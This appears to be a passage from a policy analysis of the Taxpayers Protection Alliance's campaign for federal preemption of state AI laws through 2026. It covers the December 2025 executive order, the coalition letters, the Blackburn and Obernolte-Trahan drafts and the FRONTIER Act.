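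The three laws differ. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California gives them 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). But a company can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, and an audit done for Illinois doesn't break any rule in California. The differences add work but don't force a developer to choose which state to obey. Few other states have adopted similar rules. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections, by Brennen's account.

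For frontier models, the evidence fairly strongly supports TPA's claim about a de facto standard and weakens its complaint about a patchwork. TPA can still object that voters in Texas had no say in SB 53.

California has had less influence elsewhere. Most states with privacy laws chose Virginia's model over California's stricter one. Colorado tried to lead on AI discrimination, but most other states did not follow. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, and MultiState found that none of that year's algorithmic discrimination bills became law. New York's Senate passed such a bill in 2026 and sent it to the Assembly in June.

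Colorado then repealed its 2024 act before it applied to anyone. Lawmakers had already delayed the act until June 30, 2026. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, and two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to delay enforcement, and a court order followed. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed the repeal bill, SB 189.

The replacement takes effect in January 2027. It drops the old act's duty of care, risk management programs and impact assessments, and relies mainly on notice and disclosure. Only the attorney general can enforce it.

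Opponents of the moratorium can point out that the state tried an ambitious law, heard the objections and replaced it, while nearly every other state waited to see what happened. That is roughly how Blackburn and the governors thought the system should work. TPA can answer that the correction took two years and came only after a federal lawsuit, and that companies meanwhile had to prepare for a law that never took effect.

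## TPA's campaign for federal preemption after the vote

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy. Because Congress passes it every year, members often attach unrelated measures to it. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Majority Leader Steve Scalise was looking for support to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws. Trump endorsed the idea on November 18 and said a separate bill would also work.

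Three days later TPA sent the White House a one-page paper. According to *TPA Presses White House for Consistent Federal AI Standard in New One-Pager* (2025), TPA asked the administration to work with Congress to write a single federal standard into statute, so that companies would have "a lasting standard". TPA appears to have made no public statement about the defense bill. Its emphasis on a statute may have been a response to the executive order against state AI laws that White House officials were drafting that week, since a later president can revoke an executive order.

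Scalise announced in December that the defense bill would not include preemption. In *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, MacKenzie credited this outcome to a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders and unions. MacKenzie's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had opposed the measure.

### The December 2025 executive order

Trump signed the executive order on December 11. It directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from their BEAD money for purposes other than building networks, and gave new assignments to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission.

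TPA responded the next day with *After AI Executive Order, Taxpayer Watchdog Calls for Congressionally Enacted National AI Framework* (2025). Londoño agreed with the White House that the patchwork was "an existential threat" to the AI industry. He called the task force "a laudable goal" as long as it pursued a narrow set of state rules that were unconstitutional, already preempted or otherwise unlawful. He also raised several objections.

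One of them concerned the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts have long inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not discriminate against such commerce or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. A state that banned only AI models built elsewhere would almost certainly break this rule, but one that imposes the same duty on every company selling there is much less likely to. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bars the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of the affected farms were in other states.

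Londoño urged the administration not to stretch the doctrine to attack state laws that "absent congressional statute, do not run afoul of the Constitution". This is consistent with his argument in July that Congress may override the states on AI, because it doesn't follow that the Justice Department can do so when Congress has not acted. But his warning also implies that at least some state laws TPA dislikes are probably constitutional, and that only Congress can remove them.

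In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) counted the Colorado lawsuit, the task force's first big case, as its first win. But the state replaced its AI Act before any court had ruled on whether the act was constitutional.

Londoño objected more strongly to the funding condition, which he called "a worrisome weaponization of federal grants". He warned that it could do lasting damage to federalism and said that past administrations had used the same approach to overreach on issues such as energy supply.

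Cruz had used the same tool six months earlier in the Senate's version of the moratorium. TPA appears to have said nothing about his BEAD condition at the time. It also did not object in July, when the administration's AI Action Plan proposed withholding broadband funds from states with "burdensome" AI laws. In *TPA Celebrates the Introduction of the White House AI Plan* (2025), Londoño praised the plan's "light-touch approach" and criticized only its spending on AI.

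These positions could reasonably be reconciled by arguing that Congress may attach conditions to money when it creates a grant, but a president who adds conditions to money Congress has already approved is claiming a power that belongs to Congress. Londoño did not make that distinction. He objected to tying funding to "the existence or enforcement of state AI laws", which both Cruz's text and Trump's order did. It is unclear from TPA's publications whether he always disliked the method and kept quiet while it was the moratorium's best chance of passing, or came to dislike it later.

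Londoño's last objection was to the FTC's assignment. The order told the commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs". The theory is that a state in effect requires deception if it pushes a company to change an accurate answer, perhaps to avoid unequal results for different groups. Londoño thought that letting the FTC decide which outputs are truthful could threaten First Amendment rights. This is a good objection from a group that wants fewer state laws, because a future commission could use the same power against answers that TPA would defend.

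The FTC went ahead anyway, voting 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026, to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Under the proposal, federal law would override a law like Colorado's original act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which wants to keep the state laws, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt them.

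TPA and another free-market group, the National Taxpayers Union, both had doubts about the order. In the Union's paper *Three Issues with the Trump Administration's Proposed Preemption of State AI Laws*, Nabil (2025) wrote that the administration's approach stood on "uncertain constitutional footing" and reached into areas that states have long governed.

### The coalition letters of January and March 2026

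On January 28, 2026, Williams signed a letter to Congress with representatives of 42 other organizations. Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* credits Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, with leading the effort. Most signers came from free-market groups and state think tanks, but three technology trade associations also signed: NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association.

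The signers asked for much less than the House had passed in May 2025. In *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), they supported "a targeted federal approach" that would temporarily preempt "certain" state laws specific to AI. They didn't name the laws or say how long the preemption should last. Their reasons were close to those Londoño gave in July. They warned that a few states could set "de facto national standards", and they made a milder version of the blank-canvas argument, saying they wanted to give Congress room to write a national framework.

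Two federal proposals appeared before TPA's next letter. On March 18, Senator Blackburn released a 291-page draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. TPA rejected it the next day in *TPA Urges National AI Standard Without Red Tape* (2026). Williams wanted a national standard but said it should not adopt "some of the worst and most burdensome ideas" from the states. He objected to the draft's repeal of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. He also objected to its "duty of care", which would make platforms responsible for preventing harms to minors.

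Williams also claimed that a New York bill would make it illegal for consumers to research whether to see a doctor or lawyer. He didn't name the bill, so readers could not easily check the claim.

Blackburn's draft showed the risk in TPA's strategy that Congress would write a national law stricter than most state laws. Londoño had worried in July 2025 that a rushed Congress would do this, eight months before Blackburn, who had ended the moratorium, proposed such a law.

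The White House published its own framework for Congress on March 20. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* lists seven areas that the framework covers, including child protection, free speech, intellectual property and preemption. The White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and not to create a new AI regulator.

David McGarry, TPA's research director, welcomed most of the framework. McGarry (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*, called the rules in California, Colorado and New York "heavy-handed and ill-considered." He liked the plan for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under relaxed rules. He also supported giving Americans a way to seek redress when federal agencies censor AI platforms, an idea TPA had proposed the previous fall.

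But McGarry criticized two parts of the framework. It called for stronger parental controls and suggested that parents could attest to their children's ages. McGarry argued that a company can't confirm that someone is a child's parent without collecting intrusive data about both of them. He also objected to the White House's proposed grants and tax incentives to help small businesses adopt AI, because he thought the technology could succeed without them. TPA had made the same complaint about federal spending in July.

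On March 24, Williams signed a second coalition letter, which Independent Women (2026) published. It had 32 signatures, 28 of them from organizations that had also signed in January. NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association signed again, but the Computer & Communications Industry Association, R Street and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, did not. The signers urged Congress to adopt the White House framework and praised it for recognizing "an important role for the states" in protecting children and consumers and preventing fraud.

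| | House moratorium, May 2025 | January 2026 letter | March 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long | Ten years | Temporary, with no number given | No time limit mentioned |
| Which state laws | Nearly all that regulate AI | "Certain" laws specific to AI | None named, but a national standard for AI development |
| What states keep | Laws that promote AI, criminal penalties and, less clearly, general laws | Existing laws, in general terms | Enforcement of their laws on children, fraud and consumers |
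| Federal rules in return | None | A framework to follow later | The White House framework |

The request became more modest, at least on paper. Governors and child-safety advocates had helped defeat the moratorium over these same subjects, so the March language was probably meant to reassure them. The language is also vague, because a state could protect children with an old law on child abuse or a new law on chatbots, and the signers did not say whether states would keep both.

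It is harder to tell whether TPA's own view changed. Many organizations had to agree on the text of each letter, and TPA led neither one, so the letters are better evidence of what TPA would accept than of what it would have written alone. Londoño had publicly asked for a moratorium of more than one or two years, but never specifically for ten. TPA still described state laws as an existential threat in the week of the March letter.

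### TPA's statements of June 2026

On June 2, Trump signed another executive order, which set up voluntary federal reviews of advanced AI models before release. TPA had feared a system like the Food and Drug Administration's, which requires companies to get approval before selling a new drug. In *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* (2026), McGarry wrote that the order's best feature was "the policies it declined to impose". He was much less comfortable with its leaving agencies to decide which models it covered and how they would be reviewed, and he questioned how "voluntary" the reviews would be.

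McGarry called Congress "the missing character in this drama". He thought lawmakers, not the president, should decide how to regulate AI. Eight days later, TPA made a similar request in a letter to the Senate Banking Committee, which was about to hold a hearing on AI. According to *TPA Urges Senate Banking Committee to Embrace Pro-Innovation AI Policies* (2026), TPA asked senators to address real harms through existing law and to replace the patchwork of state laws with a uniform federal framework. TPA had raised both ideas in its comments of March 2025.

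In its next letter, on June 17, TPA led a coalition that urged the Senate Commerce Committee not to combine a federal AI proposal with two children's online safety bills. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would require online platforms to do more to protect minors. The App Store Accountability Act (ASAA) would require app stores to check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. In *Coalition Warns KOSA and ASAA Would Endanger Privacy and Enable Censorship* (2026), TPA said the bills would force Americans to expose personal information to cybercriminals.

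ACT (2026), a trade group for app developers and other small technology companies, told Congress on June 3 that the White House framework had drawn children's safety into the wider AI debate. ACT opposed the ASAA too, but it offered lawmakers an alternative bill, the Parents Over Platforms Act.

TPA opposed these measures independently of the AI debate. In September 2025, it had led a coalition against the CHAT Act, which would have required age checks for chatbots (*TPA Leads Coalition Opposing CHAT Act’s Risky Age Verification Mandates*, 2025). When a House committee approved KOSA and the ASAA in March 2026, McGarry called age verification dangerous in *Watchdog Sounds Alarm on Reckless ‘Online Safety’ Bills* (2026).

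TPA then opposed a bill that contained preemption, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which combined a version of KOSA with other measures, including rules for chatbots. In May, the Tennessee Attorney General (2026) joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general who opposed the bill because it would broadly override state laws on online harms to minors, including laws on AI chatbots. In *TPA to Congress* (2026), published on June 23, TPA instead objected to the bill's new federal mandates and to what it saw as a backdoor age-verification requirement. It also thought the chatbot rules were so vague that regulators might punish an app for discussing the history of Prohibition.

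TPA did not mention the bill's preemption of state laws. Chatbot laws are probably its best example of a costly patchwork, so it was giving up something it wanted. This shows that TPA cares about the content of a federal law as well as about preempting state laws.

Blackburn abandoned the 2025 compromise partly because Congress had not passed its own protections for children online, and she put KOSA's language in her AI draft. Trading those protections for preemption is one of the more obvious ways to win votes like hers. TPA opposes that trade, which makes a deal harder.

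### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Representative Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the most serious attempt at a federal AI law in 2026. On June 4 they released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI.

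Trahan's office said the draft would displace, for example, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, along with part of another on watermarking AI content. It would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, which state attorneys general could help enforce.

The draft included federal requirements, unlike the 2025 moratorium. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, which the draft defined as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

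Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor of state protections into a federal ceiling. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry and labor groups as well.

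TPA appears to have taken no public position on the draft. It sent a letter to the Banking Committee six days after the release but didn't mention the draft in its summary of the letter, so any account of its view is a guess. TPA would presumably like the preemption of development laws, since Londoño's argument about borderless technology is strongest for those laws. Three years is also a little longer than the one or two he had dismissed as too short. The daily fines and required safety plans look much more like the "red tape" that TPA criticized in Blackburn's draft.

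Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23. It focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its narrow preemption clause would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, their protections for minors and their control over what state agencies buy. The bill would probably leave most of the 2026 chatbot laws in place, so it would do little about the part of the patchwork that most affects small companies.

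### Where preemption stands in December 2026

Congress has still not passed a law that preempts state AI laws in general. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. TPA has asked for a statute since the Senate vote, but the federal measures against state laws are the December 2025 order, the White House framework and the FTC's proposed statement, none of which is a statute.

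The leading bill has moved further from what TPA wants. On November 19, Trahan published an explanation of the FRONTIER Act that called for "floor preemption", in which federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report a safety incident, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. Companies would still have to follow the strictest state's law, which Londoño wanted the moratorium to prevent.

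Democrats will take control of the House in January 2027. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
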